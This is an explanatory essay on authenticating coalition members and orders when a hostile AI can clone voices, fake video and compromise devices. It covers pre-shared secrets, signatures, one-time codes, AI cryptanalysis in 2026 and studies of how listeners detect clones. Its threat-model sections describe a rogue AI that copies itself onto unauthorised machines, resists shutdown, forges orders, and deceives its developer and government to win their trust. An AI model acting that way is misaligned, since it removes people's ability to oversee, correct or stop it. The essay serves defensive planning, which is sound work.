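# Authenticating Coalition Members and Messages When AI Can Impersonate People

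## What a coalition has to verify, and against what kind of adversary

Authentication means establishing who someone is and where a message came from. People do most of it without noticing, by recognising a colleague's voice, face, writing style or phone number. Software can now imitate all of these. It can produce a voice clone (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person), generate live video of a face, and copy someone's writing style from their old mail. Criminals use such tools mainly to steal money. Authentication is harder for a group of people trying to act together against an AI system that is trying to stop them.

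Suppose people at several organisations (an AI developer, two cloud companies, a power utility, a ministry) come to believe that an AI system is acting against them. It has copied itself onto machines nobody gave it, and it resists attempts to shut it down. They form a coalition, a group of people who have agreed to act together and must exchange orders they can rely on. Their adversary is the AI system, or people using one, trying to pose as members or insert false orders. Most members have never met, and nearly all their communication runs over equipment the adversary may be able to reach.

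*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND began running in spring 2025. The players, who included current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. The players wanted secure communications and backup systems, an advance plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and a way to arrange targeted shutdowns with the companies that run the machines. Acting on any of these would eventually mean someone telling a stranger at another organisation to switch something off, and the stranger would have to decide whether to believe them.

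The example from here on is a coalition of 300 members at 12 sites, an average of 25 per site. Early one morning, the members receive an order in the name of the coordinator at site 1: "disconnect site 7 at 06:00". The same wording could appear in two situations. Site 7 could be a data centre where the adversary is running, in which case the order is genuine and urgent. Or site 7 could be the only site the adversary has failed to get into, and this is a spoofed order, one that appears to come from a member but does not.

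### Five questions about one order

"Is it real?" bundles together several questions, and people easily take the answer to one for the answer to another.

1. Is this the person named? A caller claims to be the coordinator.
2. Did that person send this message? The coordinator exists and is on duty, but somebody else may have typed the order from the coordinator's account.
3. Is the message unaltered and fresh? The coordinator may have written "site 4", and somebody changed the digit on the way. Or the text is genuine to the last letter and dates from last month's drill. Reusing an old genuine message in this way is a replay.
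4. May that person give this order? A real member can send a real message and still have no authority to cut off a site.
5. Does that person give it freely? The coordinator may be acting under threat. A member who has been deceived, or who has changed sides, raises a related problem that no identity check can solve.

In September 2026, the FBI's Newark office described a phone scam that depends on victims confusing whether an agent exists with whether that agent is the caller. According to Instantnewsbellaire's *FBI Warns of New Phone Scam Using Real Agents' Names*, callers make the number of a real federal office appear on the victim's screen and give the name of an agent who works there. When a careful victim calls the office to check, the office correctly confirms that the agent exists, and the victim takes this as proof of who made the call.

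### Believing a fake and refusing the genuine

Any check can accept a fake (false acceptance) or reject something genuine (false rejection). Making a check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A forum post, *Practical advice for secure virtual communication*, illustrates this trade-off within a family. It suggests that two relatives each keep the same twenty random sentences on paper, ask for one of them when in doubt, and cross it out after use. It then gives the example of a panicked call from Hong Kong, in which the caller claims to have lost both their wallet and the sheet of paper and asks for money. Insisting on the sentence may strand a real traveller, but making an exception would let impostors avoid the check by using the same excuse.

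A coalition's adversary gains when members reject genuine messages as well as when they accept fake ones, whereas a fraudster gains only when a fake is accepted. A coalition that doubts its own genuine orders comes to a halt, even if no fake gets through. This doubt is also hard to dispel. When a trick of the light in a video seemed to give Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a sixth finger, rumours spread that he was dead and the video was synthetic. He posted another video from a coffee shop, holding up his hands to show five fingers on each, but many people remained unconvinced.

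An adversary can create doubt with little effort by sending many fake orders, even if most of them are caught. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine orders. If half of all incoming orders are genuine, 95% of those that pass are genuine. But if the adversary sends nineteen fakes for every genuine order, then out of 2,000 orders, 95 of the 100 genuine ones pass, and so do 95 of the 1,900 fakes. The check's error rates have not changed, but an order that passes now has only a 50% chance of being genuine. Members who work this out will start refusing every order.

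Numbers of people matter too. If each of the 300 members has a 1% chance of falling for a particular spoofed order, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Among the 25 people at site 7 alone it is 22%, and one person with access to the right cabinet may be enough. For a genuine order the sum runs the other way. If isolating site 7 takes somebody at each of the other eleven sites to close a link, and each of the eleven has a 5% chance of refusing, all of them act only 57% of the time. (These figures assume that members err independently. They don't, since a good fake fools many people at once, so the figures give only a sense of scale.)

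A coalition also has to decide what members should do when no order gets through. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that people who control critical infrastructure may need a protocol for shutting it down without further instructions if nobody can reach them. Such a default removes the adversary's incentive to block genuine orders, but it also lets the adversary trigger a shutdown by cutting communications instead of forging an order.

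### Secrets, keys, channels and devices

Most of the available checks rest on a handful of ideas from cryptography and security engineering.

A pre-shared secret is information that members exchange safely in advance and later use to prove who they are. It can be a code word, a sheet of sentences or a long random number stored in two phones. Schneier on Security's *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025) describes one method. Two people sit at the same computer, and each scans a pattern from the screen into a phone app. From then on, the apps produce short, time-based codes that the two people can use to check each other's identity. The weakness of any shared secret is that anyone who can check it can also use it. If all 300 members know the same code word, each of them can pose as any other, and so can an adversary who learns it from one member.

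Key pairs avoid this problem. A member's device generates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the member's control and a public key that anyone may see. To sign an order, the device uses the private key and the text to calculate a string of digits, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes "site 7" to "site 1", the test fails. With a sound scheme, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A digital signature is therefore mathematical proof that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular message.

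A valid signature shows that nobody altered the text. It shows that the message is fresh only if the signed text includes a date or serial number, and that it came from the coordinator only if the key is really the coordinator's and nobody else can use it. It doesn't show whether the coordinator had the authority to send the message or was coerced into signing it. Public keys don't need to be secret, but members must know whose they are. If an adversary gets its own public key onto the members' list under the coordinator's name, it can sign orders that members will accept as the coordinator's. Persuading people to use such tools is also hard. The forum essay *GenAI and a skeptical hypothesis world* argues for a norm of signing everything, but admits that no system for issuing and managing keys has caught on, mostly because people don't want to learn about it. The programmer behind *Weekend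 project* (2026), who used an AI coding tool to build a phone app for rotating identity codes, doubts that even a handful of friends and family could be persuaded to try it.

Entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess. A secret drawn from N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits of entropy, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random six-digit code has about 20 bits, and six words picked by dice from a list of 7,776 have about 78. The number of possibilities depends on what the guesser already knows. A mother's maiden name has no entropy for an adversary who has the family records, even though a stranger would have many surnames to try.

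The number of bits a secret needs depends on how the adversary can test its guesses. If it must try each guess on a live person, it gets perhaps three attempts at the six-digit code before the person hangs up, which gives it a three-in-a-million chance of success. If it has captured data that lets it test guesses on its own computers, it can make many more attempts. At an assumed rate of a billion guesses a second, it could try every possible 40-bit secret in 18 minutes, but trying every 80-bit secret would take 38 million years.

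A second channel is a separate means of communication used to confirm what arrived on the first, such as a phone call about an email. If the email and the call both arrive on the same phone, the channels are not fully separate, because both depend on that phone.

The phone is an endpoint, the device on which somebody writes, signs or reads a message. Encryption and signatures protect messages between endpoints, but an adversary who has compromised an endpoint can read the text before it is encrypted or get the device to sign something its owner never saw. Similarly, one reader of Schneier on Security noted that the paired codes give Alice confidence only that she is talking to whoever has Bob's phone.

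### Three levels of adversary

How far any of this helps depends on what the adversary can do.

An imitating adversary uses public material to clone voices, fake faces, copy writing styles and falsify caller numbers, but it controls none of the coalition's accounts or devices. It can call site 7 in the coordinator's voice, but it can't produce a secret it has never seen or answer when someone calls the coordinator back on a number recorded earlier. Almost any check agreed in advance will stop this adversary, as long as people do the check.

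An intruding adversary also controls some accounts and devices, and the members do not know which ones. A fake order can come from the coordinator's own account and refer correctly to yesterday's conversation. Code words that somebody once emailed are no longer secret. A call-back to confirm the order may reach a phone that the adversary controls, and a compromised laptop may sign whatever it receives. Because the adversary controls only some of the equipment, the coalition has to combine checks so that at least one runs through equipment the adversary does not control.

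A dominant adversary controls most networks and predicts people well. It can decide which members hear from each other, delay a genuine order, or work out which argument will persuade a particular shift leader. The coalition can still use in-person meetings, paper, and hardware that has never been connected to a network. It can also still use random secrets, because being good at predicting people doesn't help the adversary guess 80 random bits. However, the adversary can still persuade someone who knows the secret to reveal it.

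Gruetzemacher grades hostile AI systems on two scales, how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. The levels above combine the two, but a system can rank high on one and low on the other. Gruetzemacher describes a highly capable system that has only just escaped and has no redundant machines yet, and also a swarm of mediocre agents running on consumer devices. The swarm could well be the worse of the two for authentication. If codes are kept on a sheet of paper in a drawer, the newly escaped system cannot read them, but the swarm may be running on the phone that someone used to photograph the sheet.

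A coalition will often not know which level of adversary it faces. The players in the RAND exercises could not tell at first whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had attacked them, and Smith and colleagues report that the players favoured incompatible responses to the three. For authentication at least, a coalition in doubt should assume that some of its own devices are already compromised, because checks that can withstand an intruder also stop an imitator.

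### Impersonation at present

The two lower levels already exist, with people operating the tools. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April somebody had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. The attackers would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a malicious link, supposedly for the move, that gave them access to the target's personal accounts. A campaign like this starts with imitation and becomes intrusion once an account is compromised, and the FBI noted that the attackers could then use the contacts they found there to reach further officials.

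A second alert, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), followed in December. It dated the activity back to 2023 and added White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress to the list of people impersonated. The attackers would open with a subject the target knew well and ask almost at once to switch to an encrypted app such as Signal. There they would continue the conversation, sometimes talking about a meeting with the president or a seat on a company board, before asking for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer, an introduction to an associate, or an authentication code that would link the attacker's device to the target's contact list. The introduction and the code would be worth more than money to an adversary trying to map a coalition. The FBI advised people to find the official's number independently and call it,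 and to agree on a secret word with their families. It also recommended looking out for distorted hands and lagging voices, but acknowledged that AI-generated content is now often difficult to identify.

Attempts like these are common, though surveys do not show them becoming more so. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen social engineering attempts (attempts to manipulate staff) by phone call in the past year, and 36% by video call. A year earlier, Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gave 43% for faked audio calls and 37% for faked video calls among 302 security leaders. The question may have been worded differently in the two surveys.

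Losses are harder to interpret. Americans reported nearly $893 million lost to AI-enabled scams in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida*. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts this at 22,364 complaints out of more than a million, or roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of the money, and adds that the count includes only cases where the victim recognised the AI and reported it. Such a count will miss convincing voice clones. Much impersonation still doesn't involve AI. Fake police officers and federal agents took more than $1.6 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, according to FBI figures in Help Net Security's *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims* (2026), and AI was evident in only some of those cases. The use of AI video in live calls is newer. In July 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were using it to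 pose as executives and officials, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership* reports. Nearly all of these victims had no agreed verification procedure, so we can infer little from the figures about how a prepared group would do.

### Whether a hostile AI would need to impersonate anyone

People who write about AI takeover have mostly treated communication as a problem of secrecy. One proposal on an internet forum for countering a rogue AI of roughly human ability is to give key decision-makers access to the kind of secure rooms governments use for classified discussions. The reasoning is that an AI able to break into phones would see everything humans planned, while they would see little of what it planned. A secure room also solves authentication for the people inside it, because they can see each other, but site 7 is outside the room and still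 needs a way to authenticate the order it receives.

The main objection is that a strong enough AI would have no use for forged orders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that defensive technology could thwart the misaligned AI that takes over the world in the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that once the first superintelligence has the trust of the company that built it and of the US government, and is deceiving both, it has more skill and a stronger position than its opponents. Such an AI would not bother to fake the coordinator's voice, because the coordinator would be asking it for advice. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes how an AI might gain that trust through visible success. Much of its persuasive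 power would come from this trust, so it would not need to be very good at arguing.

There might also be no coalition to protect. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses the view that an AI would make slow, clandestine moves that never set off a collective alarm, and that humans would be unlikely to unite against it. Kokotajlo expects much the same inside the company that built the AI, where some employees would conclude that it was evil but fail to convince enough of the others. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, adds that the AIs in such a world would be developing the defensive technology and could build poor versions of whatever stood in their way. A coalition could therefore put little trust in signatures if the adversary wrote the signing software.

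These arguments are persuasive about the top of the scale, but much less so further down. Kokotajlo allows that real events would probably be less clean than the scenario and could look more like a messy war, though he still thinks humanity's position would be grim. In a messy war, some people would already distrust the AI. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control is impossible from cases where it is extremely costly, and argues that security engineering can move some from the first group into the second. This means relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, for example by using hardware that will not act without cryptographic authorisation. Gruetzemacher builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, which aims to leave a superintelligent attacker only routes that carry a serious risk of failure or detection, such as persuading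 people. Forging the coordinator's order carries very little risk for an AI, but if it has to persuade the coordinator instead, the coordinator may tell somebody.

Authentication therefore matters most against adversaries of middling strength, which can clone voices and take over accounts but aren't trusted by the people in charge. Nobody knows how wide this middle range is, and most of the disagreement is about that. If AI systems go from clumsy to universally trusted without anyone catching them in between, the range is narrow and these precautions will rarely change the outcome. The range is wider if some systems are caught early, or if, as one commenter on *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* suggests, humans face rogue AIs with many safe ones on their own side. People who use AI to impersonate others already fall within this range.

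## Designing for an adversary that knows the procedure

A coalition of 300 people needs written procedures so that the night shift at site 7, for example, knows what a valid order looks like, whom to call about it and when to refuse. The coalition should assume that the adversary will read these procedures too. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued this for military ciphers in his 1883 essay *La cryptographie militaire*, which listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without doing harm. Another was that the correspondents could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Together, the two requirements confine the secrecy to the key, which is small and easy to replace.

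The mathematician Claude Shannon restated the principle in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and people usually quote his version as "the enemy knows the system". Shannon called the assumption pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because somebody eventually finds out how any system works. He also assumed that the enemy knows how likely each possible key is, which matters whenever members make up their own secrets.

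The principle suits a coalition because so many people have to learn the procedure. Suppose each member has a one in a thousand chance per month of leaking the manual, perhaps by forwarding it to an account the adversary reads. If the leaks are independent, the adversary has a 97% chance of getting the manual within a year. Changing the procedure would mean retraining people at 12 sites, and the new manual would immediately face the same risk of leaking. Changing a key takes minutes once members have a safe way to deliver the new one. Members can test the procedure by imagining that the adversary has the whole manual. If they would then have to change anything other than their keys, the procedure relies on its own secrecy. For instance, the adversary will learn from the manual that duress signals exist, so only the particular signals can be secret.

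### What the adversary can learn without the manual

A capable adversary could reconstruct much of the procedure by watching people follow it. Suppose it can see who contacts whom and when, but not what they say. It notices that whenever site 1 sends a certain kind of message, the receiving site rings a particular desk within four minutes, and that no equipment goes offline until the call ends. A few drills are enough to show that the coalition uses call-backs and which phone they depend on. The adversary can also send one site a fake order with no serial number and another site a fake with an old one, then compare the responses. A member who explains why they refused an order helps the adversary, so refusals should be brief and always worded the same way.

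The adversary can also predict what people choose when they try to choose at random. *A Birthday Present Every Eleven Wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, 2012) estimated that a thief who guesses bank PINs from the owner's date of birth could use a card from one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets. If four-digit PINs were truly random, a thief with six guesses per card would need about 1,700 wallets. German operators of the Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War were supposed to choose random letters for each message. Some used a girlfriend's name or neighbouring keys on the keyboard, which helped the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park. An AI system that has read ten years of a member's mail would know much more about them than their birthday. Members should therefore use dice or a trustworthy machine to choose their secrets. Five throws of a die can pick one word from a list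 of 7,776.

### When a secret method buys time

Keeping the method secret can still help. An adversary that doesn't know about site 7's paper list of serial numbers may waste its first forgery, and the failed attempt warns the coalition. If the coalition needs only two weeks to finish its work, a procedure that takes the adversary three weeks to understand is good enough.

AI companies are relying on this kind of delay now. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to other schemes in the first half of 2027. Secrecy makes sense here because few people need to know the methods, and the replacement schemes don't depend on keeping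 them secret. The delay could still end early if the findings leak or somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and the companies acknowledge that theirs are not the only research labs. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that recent break-ins at AI companies suggest that thieves could steal any code-breaking methods the companies discover.

A coalition's procedure rarely meets these conditions, since hundreds of people have to know it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. SIKE, a candidate for a US cryptographic standard, could be broken in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Because SIKE's designers had published it, outsiders could find the flaw while it was still a candidate. A coalition can get some of the same benefit by giving a few members the manual and asking them to forge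 an order. It can then keep the manual private as an extra obstacle, provided the checks would still work if the manual leaked.

### Hard problems and unlimited computing power

An adversary that can't steal or guess the coordinator's private key may be able to calculate it, because the public key contains, in principle, enough information to work it out. In RSA, a widely used public-key method, the public key includes the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can sign as the coordinator. A computer can multiply the primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from a large enough product in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call this kind of protection computational security. Nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist, so confidence in RSA rests on the fact that many people have looked for one and failed.

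Public-key schemes need a mathematical problem with a particular structure, easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without the key. Researchers have found only a handful of these problems. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), thinks too few people have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides hold the same key, don't need that structure. Their designers deliberately make them messy, and Green expects this to protect them better against AI.

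Some schemes never give the adversary enough information to identify the key, so even a computer of unlimited speed could only guess. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. It is much less convenient, because members have to exchange secret keys in advance and use them up as they go. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how much a coalition trusts that the problems behind other schemes are hard, and AI systems made progress on several of them in 2026.

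### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

HAWK is a signature scheme proposed for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most current signature schemes if large enough ones are built. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to attack it. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's. One AI agent dismissed the idea as infeasible, but a second then found the symmetry and a way to exploit it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organisation.

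The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength in bits. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, Anthropic estimates that recovering a key takes 2³⁸ steps, about 67 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ the designers had expected. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 28,000 years. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The designers withdrew it about 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had known about the attack since June.

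No scheme in use became weaker as a result, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes. But the attack does undermine confidence in expert review. Green points out that it needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. A coalition should therefore be wary of any signature scheme that is only a few years old. Anthropic told HAWK's designers what it had found, but a hostile AI could keep such a flaw secret and use it to forge signatures on orders.

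Mythos Preview also made an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, so full AES is unaffected. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is far more than is possible.

The factoring records of September 2026 came from engineering more than mathematics. Early that month, Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used a known algorithm and that AI coding agents helped adapt the software to graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. Later in September, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit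 RSA-896 in ten days with similar help from Claude. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* says that this took about 30 GPU-years and up to 2,048 GPUs at once. Weis stressed that the algorithm itself had not become significantly faster and that 2,048-bit keys, a common size today, were not at risk.

The gap in difficulty between the record and a 2,048-bit key is larger than their lengths suggest. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The usual conversion formula gives about 75 bits for RSA-896, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Breaking a 2,048-bit key this way would therefore take tens of billions of times as much computing as Weis used. A 1,024-bit key would take only about thirty times as much, or roughly five months on 2,048 GPUs. If any old door controller or industrial device in the coalition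 still accepts orders signed with 1,024-bit keys, an adversary with a large data centre could plausibly forge those orders.

A forger may not need to factor the key. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found a faster way to forge some 1,024-bit RSA signatures, according to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Signers add fixed data to a message before signing it to make forgery harder, but the agents showed that this gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. Their attack took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. It does not break keys of 2,048 bits or more.

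None of these published results breaks a modern signature scheme, but the unpublished ones may come closer. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the schemes in which they found weaknesses. They say the new US post-quantum standards are unaffected and urge everyone to adopt them faster, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic-curve schemes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said the companies' discoveries affect some systems in current use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). US agencies also said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

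There is some doubt about the replacements too. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind two of the new standards, one of them the signature scheme ML-DSA. The attack is impractical, since it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to independent researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that, at the key sizes people use, it is also much slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Even so, Anthropic said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) that the results lower its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that both standards use,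 though it still considers the two schemes among the strongest available.

A panel of independent cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which each scheme is easy to replace. A coalition could require every order to carry valid signatures from two schemes, so that an adversary would have to break both to forge an order. One could be ML-DSA and the other SLH-DSA, a slower US standard that relies only on hash functions, which scramble data in much the same messy way as symmetric ciphers.

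How long cryptography must resist attack depends on what it protects. The signature on "disconnect site 7 at 06:00" is useless to a forger once everyone has acted on the order. Encryption has to keep secrets safe for longer. CBS News quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. If the coordinator emails next year's codes to site 7 today, an adversary that stores the email has until next year to break the encryption.

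### An authentication code that computing power cannot break

For its most dangerous orders, a coalition can use a code that doesn't depend on any hard problem. The coordinator and site 7 share two secret numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime number that anyone may know. They also have a numbered list of possible orders, which need not be secret. To authenticate order number m, the coordinator calculates a short check number, the tag:

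tag = a·m + b mod p

"Mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. Suppose p = 101, a = 17 and b = 42, and "disconnect site 7 at 06:00" is order 33. Then 17 × 33 + 42 = 603, and dividing 603 by 101 leaves a remainder of 98. The coordinator sends "33, 98" over any channel. Site 7 does the same calculation with its own copy of a and b, and accepts the order only if it also gets 98.

Now suppose that the adversary intercepts this message and wants to replace order 33 with order 34, "disconnect site 8 at 06:00". It knows that 33a + b leaves a remainder of 98. For each of the 101 possible values of a, exactly one value of b makes this true, so 101 keys remain. If the coordinator chose the key at random, all of them are equally likely. Here are some of them, with the tag that each would give order 34:

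| a | b | Tag for order 33 | Tag for order 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 65 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 32 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 17 | 42 | 98 | 14 |
| 100 | 30 | 98 | 97 |

Going from order 33 to order 34 adds *a* to the tag, so every possible tag for order 34 appears exactly once as *a* runs from 0 to 100. Any tag the adversary tries has a 1/101 chance of being right. A faster computer would list the candidates sooner but would not improve those odds.

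The same holds for any other order, because p is prime. If p were 100, replacing order 33 with order 83 would change the tag by 50a, which leaves a remainder of either 0 or 50. A forger who guessed between the two would be right half the time.

In *Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane proved that if there are K possible keys, a forger who has seen one genuine message can always achieve a success rate of at least 1/√K. The example has 101² = 10,201 keys, and no code with that many keys could hold the forger's chance below 1/101. In the 1980s, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories developed a general theory that distinguished substitution, where the forger replaces a genuine message, from impersonation, where the forger sends a message before seeing any genuine one. In the example, the chance of success is 1/101 in both cases. Simmons was working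 on ways to monitor nuclear test bans with seismic sensors in another country. The host country wanted to read the sensor data, and the monitoring country needed to know that the host had not altered it. A coalition's tag likewise authenticates an order without hiding it.

The key is good for only one message. If the coordinator authenticates order 34 with the same a and b, the adversary sees the tags 98 and 14. It subtracts 98 from 14 and gets −84, which is 17 mod 101, so a = 17. Substituting that into the first message gives b = 42, and the adversary can now authenticate any order. Crossing out each key after use prevents this and also stops replays, because site 7 won't accept a second message under a used key.

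Wegman and Carter (1981), in *New Hash Functions and Their Use in Authentication and Set Equality*, showed how to use less key material. In this example, the two sides could keep the same secret a for many messages if they used a fresh random b each time. The new b hides a·m, so the tags reveal nothing about a. They also showed how to first reduce a long message to a short number with a secretly chosen function, so members aren't limited to a numbered list of messages.

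A forger with three attempts against p = 101 has a 3% chance of success, which is too high when a data centre shutdown is at stake. With p = 1,000,003, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance, and members can still do the arithmetic on a pocket calculator. The two secret numbers then amount to about 40 bits. An adversary could try every combination within minutes, but about a million keys would fit the message it saw, and it would have no way to choose among them. If members can trust a device to do the arithmetic, a prime such as 2¹²⁷ − 1 reduces the chance per attempt to about one in 10³⁸.

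Distributing the keys is the hard part. If all 12 sites shared a single sheet, any of them could pose as the coordinator, as with a shared code word. Each pair of sites therefore needs its own sheet, or 66 in total. Giving a sheet to every pair of members would take 44,850, so it is best to reserve the code for a few dangerous orders between sites and use digital signatures for the rest.

The proof also assumes that the key was truly random and stayed secret. If the coordinator makes up the numbers, and the adversary knows the coordinator well enough to narrow a down to ten equally likely values, then after seeing one message it can forge another with a one in ten chance, however large p is. Computers can also generate guessable keys. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming error in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, left only 32,768 possible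 keys of a given type and size. A coalition that doesn't trust its own machines can use dice. Eight throws of a die have 1,679,616 equally likely outcomes. Members can number these from zero, use the number they get as a or b if it is below 1,000,003, and otherwise throw all eight again.

They then have to copy the sheet and deliver it without exposing it. If they send it by encrypted email, the code is only as strong as the encryption, so its security again depends on a problem being hard to solve. If someone photographs the sheet in a drawer at site 7, the adversary can calculate a correct tag for any order under every key not yet crossed out.

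## How well people recognise cloned voices and faked video

The shift leader at site 7 decides whether a caller sounds like the coordinator before thinking to ask for a tag or a signature. People judge voices without trying, so a coalition can't stop its members from doing it.

### How software produces a voice or a face

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes two ways of faking a particular person's voice. In voice cloning, a program reduces a recording of the person to a list of numbers that captures how they sound. A speech model trained on many other speakers then uses this list to turn written text into speech in that person's voice. In voice conversion, an impostor speaks, and the software keeps the words and the pitch pattern but substitutes the target's voice.

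The speech model has already learned general speech patterns, so it needs only a short recording of the target. Some tools can clone a voice from five seconds of recording and others need about 20, according to the security specialist Perry Carpenter in Gazeta News' *Golpe com inteligência artificial clona voz de capitão da polícia na Flórida* (2026). A recording of a coordinator speaking at a public event is more than enough.

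Live face-swap software finds the impostor's face in each video frame, measures its position and expression, and draws the target's face over it in the same pose. Jason Thatcher, whose company makes deepfakes for staff training, demonstrated this to a television reporter in FOX 35 Orlando's *Deepfake video that triggered real deputy response leads to arrest*. Within seconds of taking her photo, he appeared on live video with her face, though he noted that his hair didn't match.

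### Sounding human and sounding like the coordinator

Judging whether a voice is a real recording is different from judging whether it belongs to a particular person. A clone may sound perfectly human but not much like the coordinator, and a bad line may make the real coordinator sound like a machine.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners using recordings of 220 speakers and clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs. Of these listeners, 304 heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some clips were synthetic. When a pair consisted of a genuine voice and its clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, and about a quarter of listeners answered "same" for every such pair.

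The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They found this harder, although they knew what they were listening for and had heard examples of both. They identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the genuine voices as real, where guessing would give 50%.

Longer clips and spontaneous speech made the fakes easier to spot. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for read sentences and 77% for unscripted answers. The paper therefore suggests keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. However, the cloned voices it tested read out transcripts of what real people had said, so an AI system that composes its own answers in a live conversation might be harder or easier to spot.

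Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected far more data on the question of who is speaking. They asked 1,290 listeners for 124,876 same-or-different judgements on the voices of 100 American public figures. Two thirds of the judgements concern artificial blends of two voices, so the figure for clones of the same speaker rests on 4,024. Listeners in both studies answered "same" least often for different speakers and more often for clones, but the levels differ a good deal:

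| What listeners compared | "Same" in Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same" in Tang and Groh (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one genuine recording | – | 91% |
| Two genuine clips of one speaker | 100% | 69% (separate recordings) |
| A genuine voice and its clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

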